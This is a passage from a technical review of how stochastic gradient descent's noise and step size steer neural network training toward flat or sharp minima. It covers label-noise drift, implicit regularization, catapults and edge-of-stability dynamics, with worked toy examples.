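These results concern the search for the lowest training loss. If many valleys in a large network reach zero loss, depth cannot explain why a run ends in one rather than another. The formula for r also requires every Hessian eigenvalue to be non-zero wherever the gradient vanishes, so it doesn't apply to the connected surfaces of minima that Cooper described. The comparison with annealing therefore explains well why a small constant learning rate can get stuck, but it doesn't by itself predict that a run with a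 decayed rate will find a flatter minimum.

### Watching a run change valleys

In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for valley changes in a fully connected network trained on MNIST digits. They ran SGD with a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05, then trained copies of the network from many points in the run using full-batch gradient descent. Without noise, each copy should descend within the valley it already occupies, so its endpoint shows which valley SGD was in when the copy was made.

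Copies that branched early ended at sharper minima with higher test loss than copies that branched later. Yang and colleagues measured flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. Some of the increase in flatness during full-batch training came from a symmetry of the network that lets weights shift between layers without changing the output. Yang and colleagues argue that this effect was similar in all the copies, so it can't explain why those that branched later ended at flatter minima.

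To decide when the hopping stopped, they compared the errors the copies made. The similarity of two endpoints is the number of test images that both misclassify, divided by the number that at least one misclassifies. The freezing time is the earliest branching time such that, for copies branched from then on, every pair of endpoints has a similarity above a fixed threshold. In most settings, freezing occurred by the time the network first classified every training image correctly. The measure is indirect, since copies that branch late share more of their training and might make similar errors for that reason alone.

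Yang and colleagues then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting from the same initial weights. As η/B increased, freezing came later in training, and the endpoints of repeated runs were further apart and, on average, flatter. Test accuracy varied only weakly. The best run at each setting tended to be more accurate when the noise was stronger, but a wider spread of outcomes also raises the expected maximum over 20 runs. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that noise selects flatter minima than that those minima generalise better.

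This result seems to conflict with the table above, in which a lower learning rate gives a stronger long-run preference for the flat valley. Yang and colleagues resolve this with a two-coordinate model. One coordinate, y, represents training progress. The other crosses between two equally deep valleys, one always flatter than the other by the same factor. As y increases, both valleys flatten and the barrier between them rises from zero. The noise weakens as the valleys flatten because it is proportional to the Hessian.

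Early in training, the weights in this model cross easily between the two valleys and are more often in the flatter one. At any fixed y, stronger noise reduces this imbalance, as in the table. But the imbalance also grows with y, and stronger noise keeps the weights crossing until a larger y. This second effect is larger within the range where the approximation holds, so the probability of ending in the flatter valley rises with noise. Simulations with 2,000 runs per setting, half of them started on each side, gave the same result. Both valleys remain stable under plain gradient descent, so this kind of selection does not depend on the stability threshold.

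### Are there barriers to cross?

The waiting times are a serious problem for any explanation that relies on SGD crossing fully formed barriers. In the two-valley example, raising the barrier from 0.05 to 0.1 increases the wait in the sharp valley at η = 0.1 from 93,000 steps to 1.4 billion. Quick escapes early in training, before the noise fades, are more plausible, but Kramers' formula is least reliable for these escapes because it assumes the barrier is high compared with the noise.

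A second objection is that the valleys may not be separate. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) trained residual and densely connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from different random starts. They joined pairs of minima by a chain of intermediate weight settings and moved each setting downhill at right angles to the chain, adding more settings wherever the loss was still high. The resulting curved paths had nearly the same training loss as the minima at their ends, and the test error rose only slightly along them. The minima still represented different networks, since the sets of test images that two of them misclassified overlapped by at most 70%.

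Draxler and colleagues concluded that the minima are better seen as points in one connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of distinct valleys. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) presents a method that reliably finds low-loss paths between minima, and suggests that such paths may exist between any two minima found by SGD, whatever the random seed or training settings. If so, the barriers that Yang and colleagues found when they interpolated between endpoints may only show that loss is high along the straight line. A calculation based on the loss along that line could then greatly overstate the barrier that SGD has to cross.

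However, SGD may be unlikely to follow a low-loss path even when one exists. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, built such paths between CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace both rose steeply away from the ends. They then started SGD at points along a path, returning the weights to it after every 15 steps. The weights drifted back to the nearer end, even where the loss was slightly higher there, and did so faster with smaller batches or higher learning rates. In this sense, noise can keep SGD from moving between two minima even without a loss barrier. But when they stopped returning the weights to the path, SGD moved away from it in other directions, so the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary training stays near one end.

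### An early choice

Waiting times are less of a problem if training settles on a minimum before the barriers have grown. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested when noise stops affecting the outcome. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies and finished training each with its own random data order and augmentation. Then they measured the error along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If it rose by less than two percentage points, they counted both copies as having reached the same linearly connected minimum.

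When the copies separated at the very start, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small one on MNIST. The rise disappeared if the copies separated after 2,000 steps, or 3% of training, for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, and after 20% of training for a 50-layer network on ImageNet. Copies that separate later also have less time to move apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with the learning-rate schedule restarted and the copies trained for the full number of steps, and got results indistinguishable from the first ones.

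This fits an early choice of region better than it fits the comparison with annealing. The CIFAR-10 network kept its initial learning rate of 0.1 until step 32,000. Noise had stopped affecting the choice between linearly separate regions 30,000 steps before that first decay, so the decay can't have fixed the choice, though the initial learning rate could still have influenced it. The test only examines the line between the two copies' final weights, so the copies may also have kept moving a long way together, or to different points within the same region.

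The MNIST results are harder to reconcile. Frankle and colleagues' small network reached the same linearly connected minimum from the start, while Yang and colleagues found separate clusters of endpoints on the same dataset. The two experiments used different networks, optimisers and criteria. The difference in criteria could matter because a loss barrier can exist on a line where the classification error barely changes.

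Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the copying test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured both loss and curvature along the line between the copies. The later the copies separated, the less the loss rose between them. The rise in curvature persisted to later separation times than the rise in loss, so copies with no loss barrier between them could still have a sharper region in the middle.

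## How does noise move the weights among connected minima?

Even if SGD settles on one region of low loss early in training, that doesn't determine where in the region it ends up. The zero-loss solutions there form a connected surface with no barriers between neighbouring points, so small random steps can carry the weights a long way. Under some kinds of noise, the weights drift steadily in one direction, even though gradient noise averages to zero.

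### Drift on the toy loss

Take the two-weight loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² again and add noise to the label, so that at each step the target is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Let the residual r be the output w₁w₂ minus the noisy target. The gradient is (r w₂, r w₁), and one step of SGD gives

w₁ → w₁ − ηr w₂ and w₂ → w₂ − ηr w₁.

Squaring both results produces the same term, −2ηr w₁w₂, in each. It cancels when we subtract, which leaves the same rule as without noise, with r in place of w₁w₂ − 1:

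w₁² − w₂² → (1 − η²r²)(w₁² − w₂²).

With a clean label, r goes to zero as the network fits its example, and the imbalance stops changing. With noisy labels, r keeps switching sign instead of settling at zero. Only r² enters the formula, so at ordinary learning rates every step reduces the imbalance. The weights drift along the curve of minima towards its flattest points, where the imbalance is zero.

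The label noise has variance 0.25. If we take this as the mean squared residual, ignoring a small contribution from fluctuations in w₁w₂, the imbalance falls by a factor of e in about 1/(0.25η²) steps. That is 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 40,000 at 0.01. The total drift over a run depends on the sum of the squared learning rates. The table compares three runs of 800 steps that start from (2, 0.5), where the sharpness is 4.25. The lowest sharpness on the curve is 2.

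| Schedule | Sharpness after 800 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 2.06 |
| 0.1 for 200 steps, then 0.01 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 throughout | 4.18 |

Decaying the learning rate early nearly stops the drift. After a tenfold decay, a run can still drift as far, but it takes a hundred times as many steps, or ten times as much training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate). With batches of B labels and label noise of variance σ², the drift per unit of training time is proportional to ησ²/B, so the ratio η/B from the noise-scale argument also sets the speed of movement along the minima.

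### Where the push comes from

Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, use a valley that makes the cause easy to see:

L(x, y) = ½λ(x)y².

The loss is zero all along the bottom, y = 0, but the curvature λ(x) across the valley varies with x. The slope along the valley is ½λ′(x)y², which vanishes at the bottom. Noise keeps y away from zero, and y² is positive on both sides, so the average push on the weights is −½λ′(x)E[y²], towards lower curvature. Nothing along the valley pulls the weights back, so these small pushes add up.

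The same reasoning works in many dimensions. Suppose the noise has covariance σ²H. The weights then spread by ησ²/(2B) in every steep direction, as in the hovering calculation, and the average push along the surface is the one that an extra loss term of

(ησ²/4B) · Tr(H)

would produce. This is the mean excess loss at which SGD hovers above a minimum. SGD drifts towards places where its own fluctuations cost less, and under this kind of noise those are the places with a smaller Hessian trace.

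Noise along the valley weakens this preference by spreading the weights out. In the simplest version of the model, the noise across the valley is κ times as strong as the noise along it, and both have constant strength. The long-run probability of finding the weights at a point is then proportional to (1/√λ)^κ, where 1/√λ is the valley's width at that point. A stretch twice as wide is twice as likely when κ = 1 and about a thousand times as likely when κ = 10.

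Yang and colleagues also tilted the valley floor slightly, so that the loss was lowest at a point sharper than the flattest part of the valley. In this version, they generated the noise by shifting the whole loss surface at random. Weak noise left SGD at the lowest-loss point. When the noise exceeded a threshold proportional to the tilt, SGD settled in flatter places. Stronger noise moved it there faster, up to the level at which training diverged. Real networks rarely reach exactly zero loss under the usual classification losses, so a threshold of this kind may matter in practice.

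### The modified loss

A second derivation starts from the step size. Gradient flow is the path that the weights would follow with infinitely small steps. Over a time η, it moves them by −η∇L + ½η²H∇L, because the gradient changes along the way. A single step of gradient descent moves them by −η∇L and misses the second part. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that, to this order, gradient descent therefore follows the gradient flow of a different loss:

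L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

The extra term penalises points where the loss is steep. It is a penalty only relative to gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that comparing a full-batch step with −η∇L would show no difference, because the two are equal.

On the toy loss with a clean label, the modified loss is L multiplied by 1 + (η/2)(w₁² + w₂²). This factor increases the loss more where the weights are larger, and Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning rates did lead gradient descent to minima with smaller weights. But the added penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it can change the path towards the curve of minima but can't move the weights once they are on the curve. It can't move them out of a local minimum either.

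Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to SGD that visits every batch once per epoch in random order. Each batch gradient depends slightly on the steps that earlier batches have already caused. Averaged over all orders, these effects cover every pair of different batches, whereas gradient flow on the full loss would also include the effect of each batch on itself. The missing terms amount to a penalty on the mean squared size of the batch gradients. For batches much smaller than the dataset, the modified loss is approximately

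L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B) Tr(C),

where C is again the covariance of the example gradients. The last term can distinguish between minima, because it is zero only where all the example gradients agree. On the toy loss with noisy labels, Tr(C) equals σ²(w₁² + w₂²) along the curve, which gives the same penalty as the fluctuation argument. For a network that fits every example exactly, the term is zero at all the global minima and only affects how SGD approaches them.

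The derivation describes the average path, not any single run. It also assumes that Smith and Le's noise scale, ηN/B, is small, but at common CIFAR-10 settings it is about 39. Smith and colleagues therefore tested the formula outside its formal range. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs at a low learning rate of 2⁻⁹ and added the penalty to the loss, with an adjustable coefficient in place of η. Test accuracy was highest at a coefficient of 2⁻⁶, which was also the best learning rate without the explicit penalty.

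In the runs without the explicit penalty, the best learning rate for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy. With the penalty at its best coefficient, the same learning rate was best for both. This match is good evidence that the modified loss captures much of the effect of a moderate learning rate in this network. It is weaker evidence about movement along a surface of minima, which the experiment did not track.

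### What label noise provably does

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* that the drift occurs in networks of any depth and width, assuming a squared-error loss, a smooth model and label noise drawn independently at every step. Their penalty is the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples. At zero error, this penalty is proportional to the trace of the Hessian.

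If the penalty has a non-zero slope along the surface of perfect fits, SGD moves a distance of at least order η^0.4 from its starting point within η^−1.6 steps and lowers the penalty. If the slope is zero, SGD stays much closer to the start over the same period. Because η^0.4 goes to zero as η does, this result shows which way SGD initially moves but not where it ends up.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, joined many such local arguments together. They proved that SGD, started near a zero-loss solution, comes close to a point where the regularised loss L + (ησ²/B)R is almost stationary. Its penalty adds up a contribution from each Hessian eigenvalue λ:

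R = −(1/2η) Σ ln(1 − ηλ/2) = Σ (λ/4 + ηλ²/16 + …).

For small learning rates, this penalty is a quarter of the trace, which agrees with the drift calculation. At higher rates, large eigenvalues count for more. With η = 0.1, the penalty is 39% higher than λ/4 for an eigenvalue of 10 and about three times λ/4 for an eigenvalue of 19. The learning rate therefore affects both how sharpness is measured and how strongly SGD prefers flatter minima. The number of steps is polynomial in 1/η. The proof requires every eigenvalue to stay below 2/η by a fixed margin, and a stationary point need not be the flattest minimum.

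Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, described the whole path in the limit of small η. They assumed that the minima form a smooth surface whose Hessian has the same number of positive eigenvalues everywhere, and that gradient flow from the starting point leads to this surface. After a number of steps proportional to 1/η², label-noise SGD has moved a finite distance along the surface, in the direction that reduces the trace of the Hessian fastest. The time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with 1/η, so at low learning rates SGD drifts along the surface much faster than it escapes from a valley.

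The theorem also covers other kinds of noise, which lead to different outcomes. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the weights wander randomly over the surface while drifting towards a smaller product of the non-zero Hessian eigenvalues. One minimum can have a smaller product than another but a larger trace.

The noise of ordinary SGD fades when the network fits its training data, and the drift fades with it. Damian and colleagues demonstrated the effect of label noise by training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or weight decay. They started from two solutions with 100% training accuracy, at either of which ordinary SGD would stay. The first came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy, and the second came from pre-training on random labels and had 48%.

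With a label-flipping probability of 0.2, SGD left both solutions. Starting from the first, it matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and starting from the second, it came within 1% of that accuracy. The Hessian trace fell as test accuracy rose, and the effect was stronger at higher learning rates. This supports the idea that noise selects among minima in a realistic network, but it doesn't show that flatness caused the improvement.

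Damian and colleagues also warn against extending their theorem to ordinary batch noise. The shape of that noise can vary with the weights in such a way that no single penalty describes the drift, and they constructed an example in which SGD cycles forever.

### Minima that compute different functions

On the toy loss, drift changes the sharpness but not the function the network computes. Blanc and colleagues gave examples where it changes both. In one, a model had to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 random measurements. It represented the matrix as UUᵀ, where U had 10,000 adjustable entries and started as the identity matrix. Training error fell quickly to zero with or without label noise. Test error levelled off at a high value without the noise but went to zero with it, over a longer period inversely proportional to η². In this model the penalty is proportional to the sum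 of the recovered matrix's eigenvalues, and minimising that sum favours low rank.

A similar effect appeared in a two-layer network that fitted a curve through 12 points. Different random starts gave visibly different curves, but with label noise they all led to simple, nearly piecewise-linear ones.

Diagonal linear networks show more exactly how the drift produces simple solutions. They are linear models in which each coefficient is uⱼ² − vⱼ², and uⱼ and vⱼ are the trained weights. For a given coefficient, uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when one of the two weights is zero, and it then equals the coefficient's absolute value. For inputs with equal variance, the Hessian trace is proportional to the sum of all the uⱼ² + vⱼ². Minimising the trace among the perfect fits therefore minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Statisticians minimise this sum to find sparse solutions, which have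 few non-zero coefficients.

Li and colleagues proved that label-noise SGD with a sufficiently small constant learning rate approaches the true coefficients from almost any starting point. If only k of d coefficients are non-zero, the number of examples it needs grows as k ln d. Gradient descent from very large initial weights, where the model behaves as if it were linear in its weights, needs a number of examples proportional to d. With 1,000 coefficients and 100 examples, gradient descent's expected error is at least 90% of the error from always predicting zero. Label-noise SGD finds a better minimum here because the true solution is sparse.

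A calculation like the one for the toy loss explains the mechanism. One SGD step on an example with residual r and inputs xⱼ multiplies the product uⱼvⱼ by exactly

1 − 4η²r²xⱼ².

The product measures how far a coefficient is from having one of its two weights at zero. Starting with small weights makes all these products small, and earlier work showed that gradient descent from small weights finds sparse solutions. Noise has the same effect by shrinking the products during training. The products keep shrinking while the residuals are large, so they shrink for longer when the training loss falls slowly. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) made this link between training speed and sparsity precise, without adding label noise.

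Full-batch gradient descent also shrinks the products, but by a factor that depends on the full gradient for each coefficient. This gradient tends to be largest for the coefficients that should be non-zero, so their products shrink most, which can favour the wrong solution. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) accordingly found that large learning rates help SGD recover sparse solutions but can hinder gradient descent.

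Most training adds no label noise, but in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) found that a high learning rate can also keep the residuals large. The weights bounce between the sides of a valley, and the training loss levels off instead of falling. The longer the loss stayed on this plateau before the learning rate was lowered, the sparser the network's features became, meaning that fewer distinct hidden units responded to a typical input. Of these results, this one is the closest to an ordinary schedule, but it rests on experiments and simple models rather than on a theorem about deep networks.

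Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, adds to the drift. On the toy loss with a decay strength of δ, each step multiplies the imbalance by (1 − ηδ)² − η²r². Decay contributes about 2ηδ to the shrinkage, and noise contributes η²r². With δ = 0.0005 and a mean squared residual of 0.25, noise contributes 25 times as much as decay at a learning rate of 0.1, but only a quarter as much at 0.001.

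Weight decay also acts indirectly, by sustaining gradient noise. A classifier that gets every training example right can lower the usual loss towards zero by enlarging its weights, and its gradient noise then disappears. Weight decay resists this growth. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) reported in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that, in image classifiers trained for many epochs, weight decay strengthened the implicit regularisation of SGD by keeping the training loss from collapsing.

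### When the drift leads to sharper minima

The theorems of Blanc, Damian and Li and their colleagues mostly concern models with a single output. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows that the preference for flatness can disappear when a model has several outputs with unequal noise. SGD's modified loss penalises fluctuations of the gradient. Near a perfect fit to the noise-free targets, the Hessian trace sums the squared gradients of the outputs with equal weight, while the fluctuation weights each one by its output's noise variance. The two quantities are proportional if all the variances are equal. Otherwise, SGD can reduce the fluctuation by accepting larger gradients in the outputs with little noise.

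A two-layer linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is enough to show this. Let the inputs be independent with variance 1, and let the task be to return both unchanged. At the relevant minima, each hidden unit carries one input to one output. Suppose the first output's labels have a noise standard deviation of 1 and the second's have one of s. Minimising the fluctuation over all the perfect fits gives these Hessian traces:

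| Noise ratio s | Trace at the minimum with least fluctuation | Lowest possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 8 |
| 100 | 145.7 | 8 |

The first hidden unit also connects to the noisy second output. The weight of this connection is zero, but its gradient is the noisy output's error multiplied by the hidden unit's activity. That gradient stays small only if the hidden unit has low activity, so its connection to the quiet output must be correspondingly strong. At s = 100, the two weights on the quiet path are about 0.12 and 8.4, and this large imbalance makes the minimum sharp.

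Xu and colleagues' theorem extends this to linear networks of any depth D that are wide enough to represent the target. In the limit of small η, every global minimum of the modified loss has the same Hessian eigenvalues, which depend only on the inputs, the target, the label noise and the depth, so the initial weights don't affect the final sharpness. If κ is now the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance, the trace lies between constant multiples of D√κ and Dκ. The selected minimum is the flattest one only when the noise is uncorrelated across outputs and has the same variance in each, and it can be arbitrarily sharp when the variances are sufficiently unequal.

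Sharpness therefore rises during training if the run starts at a point flatter than the selected minimum, and falls if it starts at a sharper one. A change in sharpness over a single run doesn't by itself show a preference for flat or sharp minima. Showing one requires comparing the endpoint with other minima of the same loss.

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction in a three-layer linear network. When the noise had a standard deviation of 10 in both outputs, the trace converged to the lowest possible value. With 10 in one output and 0.1 in the other, it rose well above that value. They found the same pattern in small ReLU networks, including one trained on MNIST with noise added to the labels. It also appeared in a recurrent network and a small transformer that learned to imitate larger networks. In all four architectures, sharpness increased with the noise ratio and then levelled off.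 They attribute this levelling off to highly unequal noise taking a very long time to have its effect. The unequal settings also had less total noise, but weaker noise alone should slow the drift without turning it towards sharper minima.

They also switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through a run of the linear network with unequal noise, and sharpness stopped rising. This is strong evidence that batch noise caused the increase, because the switch removes the fluctuation penalty at the minima without changing the loss surface.

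These results fit with the earlier theorems, since noise can't be unequal across outputs when there is only one. The label flips in Damian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment presumably affected all ten classes about equally, which would explain why the trace fell there. In language, the next word is sometimes almost certain and sometimes hard to predict. Xu and colleagues suggest that this imbalance could drive transformers towards sharper solutions, but they did not test this on a language model. Their theory keeps only the leading effect of a small learning rate and does not describe how long the drift takes. They leave open whether a very high learning rate would suppress the sharpening.

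## How does the step size itself rule out sharp minima?

The drift theorems assume that every Hessian eigenvalue stays below 2/η. If an eigenvalue at a minimum exceeds that limit, gradient descent can't settle there even without noise, because each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it began. Overshooting therefore makes some sharp minima unreachable at a given learning rate, whereas drift makes sharp minima less likely over thousands of steps.

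### The stability threshold

Consider one direction of a quadratic minimum with curvature λ, and let z be the displacement of the weights from the minimum. The loss is ½λz² and its gradient is λz, so one step of gradient descent gives

z → (1 − ηλ) z.

If ηλ is below 1, z shrinks without changing sign. Between 1 and 2, each step crosses the minimum but ends closer to it. Above 2, each step ends further away on the opposite side, and the displacement grows exponentially. This growth begins at a curvature of 2/η, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the displacement by −0.9. At 21, each step multiplies it by −1.1, so a displacement of 0.001 grows to 1 in 73 steps.

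With many weights, the displacement along each eigenvector of the Hessian evolves separately, and a single eigenvalue above 2/η is enough to make the minimum unstable. In work on stability, "sharpness" therefore usually means the largest eigenvalue and not the trace. On the toy loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² the two are equal at every minimum, which gives these limits:

| Minimum (w₁, w₂) | Sharpness | Highest stable learning rate |
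|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.02 |

### Catapults

On an exactly quadratic loss, the weights would keep moving away from the minimum forever, but on the toy loss they can reach a flatter minimum. For example, start gradient descent at (2, 0.51), near the minimum at (2, 0.5), with a learning rate of 0.6. At this rate, minima with a sharpness above 3.33 are unstable, including the nearby one. The loss climbs from 0.0002 to 0.31 in nine steps, then falls to zero as the weights settle near (1.42, 0.70), where the sharpness is 2.5. With a learning rate of 0.4, the weights instead settle at a minimum close to where they started, with a sharpness of 4.2.

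The imbalance w₁² − w₂² explains the difference. It hardly changes while the network's error is small, but the error becomes large during the blow-up, and the imbalance falls by 59% within a few steps. The curvature falls with it until training is stable again at that learning rate.

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, named this the catapult effect and analysed it in a similar model, a linear network with n hidden units, one training example and a target of zero. If f is the network's output and λ is the sum of the squared weights divided by n, gradient descent changes λ by exactly

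(ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

Let λ₀ be the initial value of λ. If the learning rate η is below 2/λ₀, the output f shrinks to zero and, in a wide network, λ hardly changes. If η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, f grows for roughly log n steps, until f²/n is no longer negligible. Because ηλ − 4 is negative, λ then falls until it is below 2/η, and training converges. If η is above 4/λ₀, λ increases and training diverges.

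Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three regimes in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with squared error. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, could be trained at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀. The initial rise in loss lasted fewer than ten steps.

The evidence on test accuracy is more mixed. With a fixed number of steps, learning rates above 2/λ₀ always gave the best accuracy, but that comparison favours high rates because runs at lower rates get less training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate). When all runs had equal training time and their learning rates were then reduced to the same low value, a wide residual network still did best above 2/λ₀. A convolutional network did equally well at every rate at which training converged, and its accuracy was unrelated to curvature.

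### Training that climbs to the threshold

A catapult requires a starting point that is too sharp for the learning rate. Many runs start far below this threshold, but it can still affect them because sharpness can rise during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that sharpness increased almost continually while it was below 2/η. They call this progressive sharpening.

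The sharpness of a VGG network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when it was trained on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow. To keep the sharpness below the threshold throughout, the learning rate would have to be under 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, sharpness tends to drop at the end of training because the loss becomes less curved as the network's predictions become more confident. Cohen and colleagues did not know why sharpness rises.

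In a small fully connected network trained at a learning rate of 0.01, sharpness reached the threshold of 200 and the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as they would on a quadratic. The oscillation grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training did not diverge. Sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling over long ones. Cohen and colleagues observed this regime, called the edge of stability, in a wide range of image classifiers and in a transformer trained on text.

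These experiments are strong evidence for the selection claim, and they involve no gradient noise. For many of the networks, when compared at equal training times, runs at different learning rates followed nearly the same path until each run reached its own threshold and left the path. After that, the learning rate determined the sharpness.

The toy loss is a poor guide to this second stage. The run at a learning rate of 0.6 ended at a sharpness of 2.5, well below its threshold of 3.33. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that matrix factorisation and two-layer networks often end further below 2/η than deep networks do. They had to construct a special function to reproduce an endpoint just under the threshold.

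In a network with nonlinear units, the limit on sharpness can also change the function the network computes. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, a tutorial (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025), demonstrates this with a two-layer ReLU network of 1,000 units, trained by gradient descent to fit a curve to 30 noisy points. As the learning rate increased from 0.01 to 0.5, the fitted curve had fewer straight pieces.

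### Why gradient descent does not diverge

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains the edge of stability with a push like the one that causes drift along a valley. Let S be the sharpness and x the displacement along the steepest direction. The loss contains the term ½Sx², and S varies with the other weights, so whenever x is non-zero, gradient descent also moves those weights towards lower S. Here the instability keeps x² above zero, as noise did in the earlier valley.

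Let y = S − 2/η be the amount by which sharpness exceeds the threshold. To a good approximation, each step gives

x → −(1 + ηy) x and y → y + η(α − ½βx²).

The coefficient α is the rate of progressive sharpening, and β, the squared length of the gradient of S, sets how strongly the oscillation reduces sharpness.

These two rules produce a cycle. While x is tiny, α pushes the sharpness above the threshold of 2/η, and the oscillation grows. At a learning rate of 0.01, for instance, a sharpness of 202 instead of 200 makes the magnitude of x double every 35 steps. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, sharpness starts to fall. When sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and sharpening resumes. Over the cycle, x² averages about 2α/β and sharpness averages about 2/η.

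Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the weights stay close to the path of a procedure that lowers the loss while keeping S ≤ 2/η. The learning rate therefore roughly caps the sharpness. When they repeated the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the predicted loss and sharpness matched the real runs. Their proof allows only one unstable direction at a time, but Cohen and colleagues had seen the next few eigenvalues also level off near 2/η.

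Weight decay can hold sharpness below this ceiling. For a quadratic loss, weight decay of strength γ lowers the limit only slightly, to 2/η − γ. But in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), a fully connected network with η = 0.02 and γ = 0.02 levelled off at a sharpness of about 80 instead of the expected 99.98, while its loss still showed the oscillations typical of the edge of stability. Shrinking all the weights also moves them towards lower sharpness, and in fully connected networks with enough weight decay, this effect outweighed progressive sharpening before sharpness reached the usual threshold. In convolutional networks the effect was weaker. Weight decay slowed the sharpening and damped the oscillations, but sharpness still settled near the usual threshold.

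### When every batch has its own curvature

Under SGD, the curvature varies from batch to batch, and this lowers the limit. Take a minimum that fits every example exactly, so that there is no gradient noise at the minimum itself. Along one direction, a batch with curvature h multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh. If h has mean a and variance v over the possible batches, the expected squared displacement changes by a factor of (1 − ηa)² + η²v at each step. It does not grow as long as

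a + v/a ≤ 2/η.

When all batches are identical, v is zero and the condition becomes the familiar a ≤ 2/η. Otherwise, the limit also depends on how much the curvature varies between examples. The table gives the highest stable learning rate for two minima that both have an average curvature of 10.

| Batch size | Every example has curvature 10 | One example in 100 has curvature 1,000, the others 0 |
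|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| All examples | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Full-batch gradient descent can settle at either minimum at the same learning rates, but small-batch SGD can't. Wu, Ma and E derived stability conditions of this kind in 2018 and concluded that SGD can stay only at minima that are flat and uniform, where "uniform" means that the curvature is similar for different examples.

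In their work on the alignment of gradient noise, Wu and colleagues replaced the two requirements with one. Near a perfect fit the noise covariance is about 2L·H, so the noise alone makes the expected loss after a step at least η²‖H‖²/B times the loss before it, where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian. Stability requires this factor to be at most 1, so

‖H‖ ≤ √B/η,

with a correction if the alignment is imperfect. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 64, the bound is 80. Gradient descent at this rate could settle at a minimum with any number of eigenvalues just under 20, but 16 eigenvalues of 20 would already use up SGD's entire allowance, since √(16 × 20²) = 80. The bound is not a function of η/B alone. Multiplying both settings by four halves it, which is another reason for the linear scaling rule to fail at high rates.

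This kind of escape is much faster than crossing a barrier. A small displacement raises the loss, the higher loss strengthens the noise, and the stronger noise raises the loss further. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the height to climb, rather than exponentially as in Kramers' formula. To test this, Wu and colleagues ran gradient descent until it had nearly converged and then switched to SGD at the same learning rate, so only the sampling of batches could dislodge the weights. In their small models, SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps. After the switch, the loss also grew exponentially in VGG-19 and a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

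The bound held throughout training in the experiments, and it was close to the measured norm for some of the VGG networks, especially with small batches. But it is only a necessary condition, and the theory covers squared error near a perfect fit. The bound doesn't specify the sharpness at which an ordinary SGD run will level off.

### Batch sharpness

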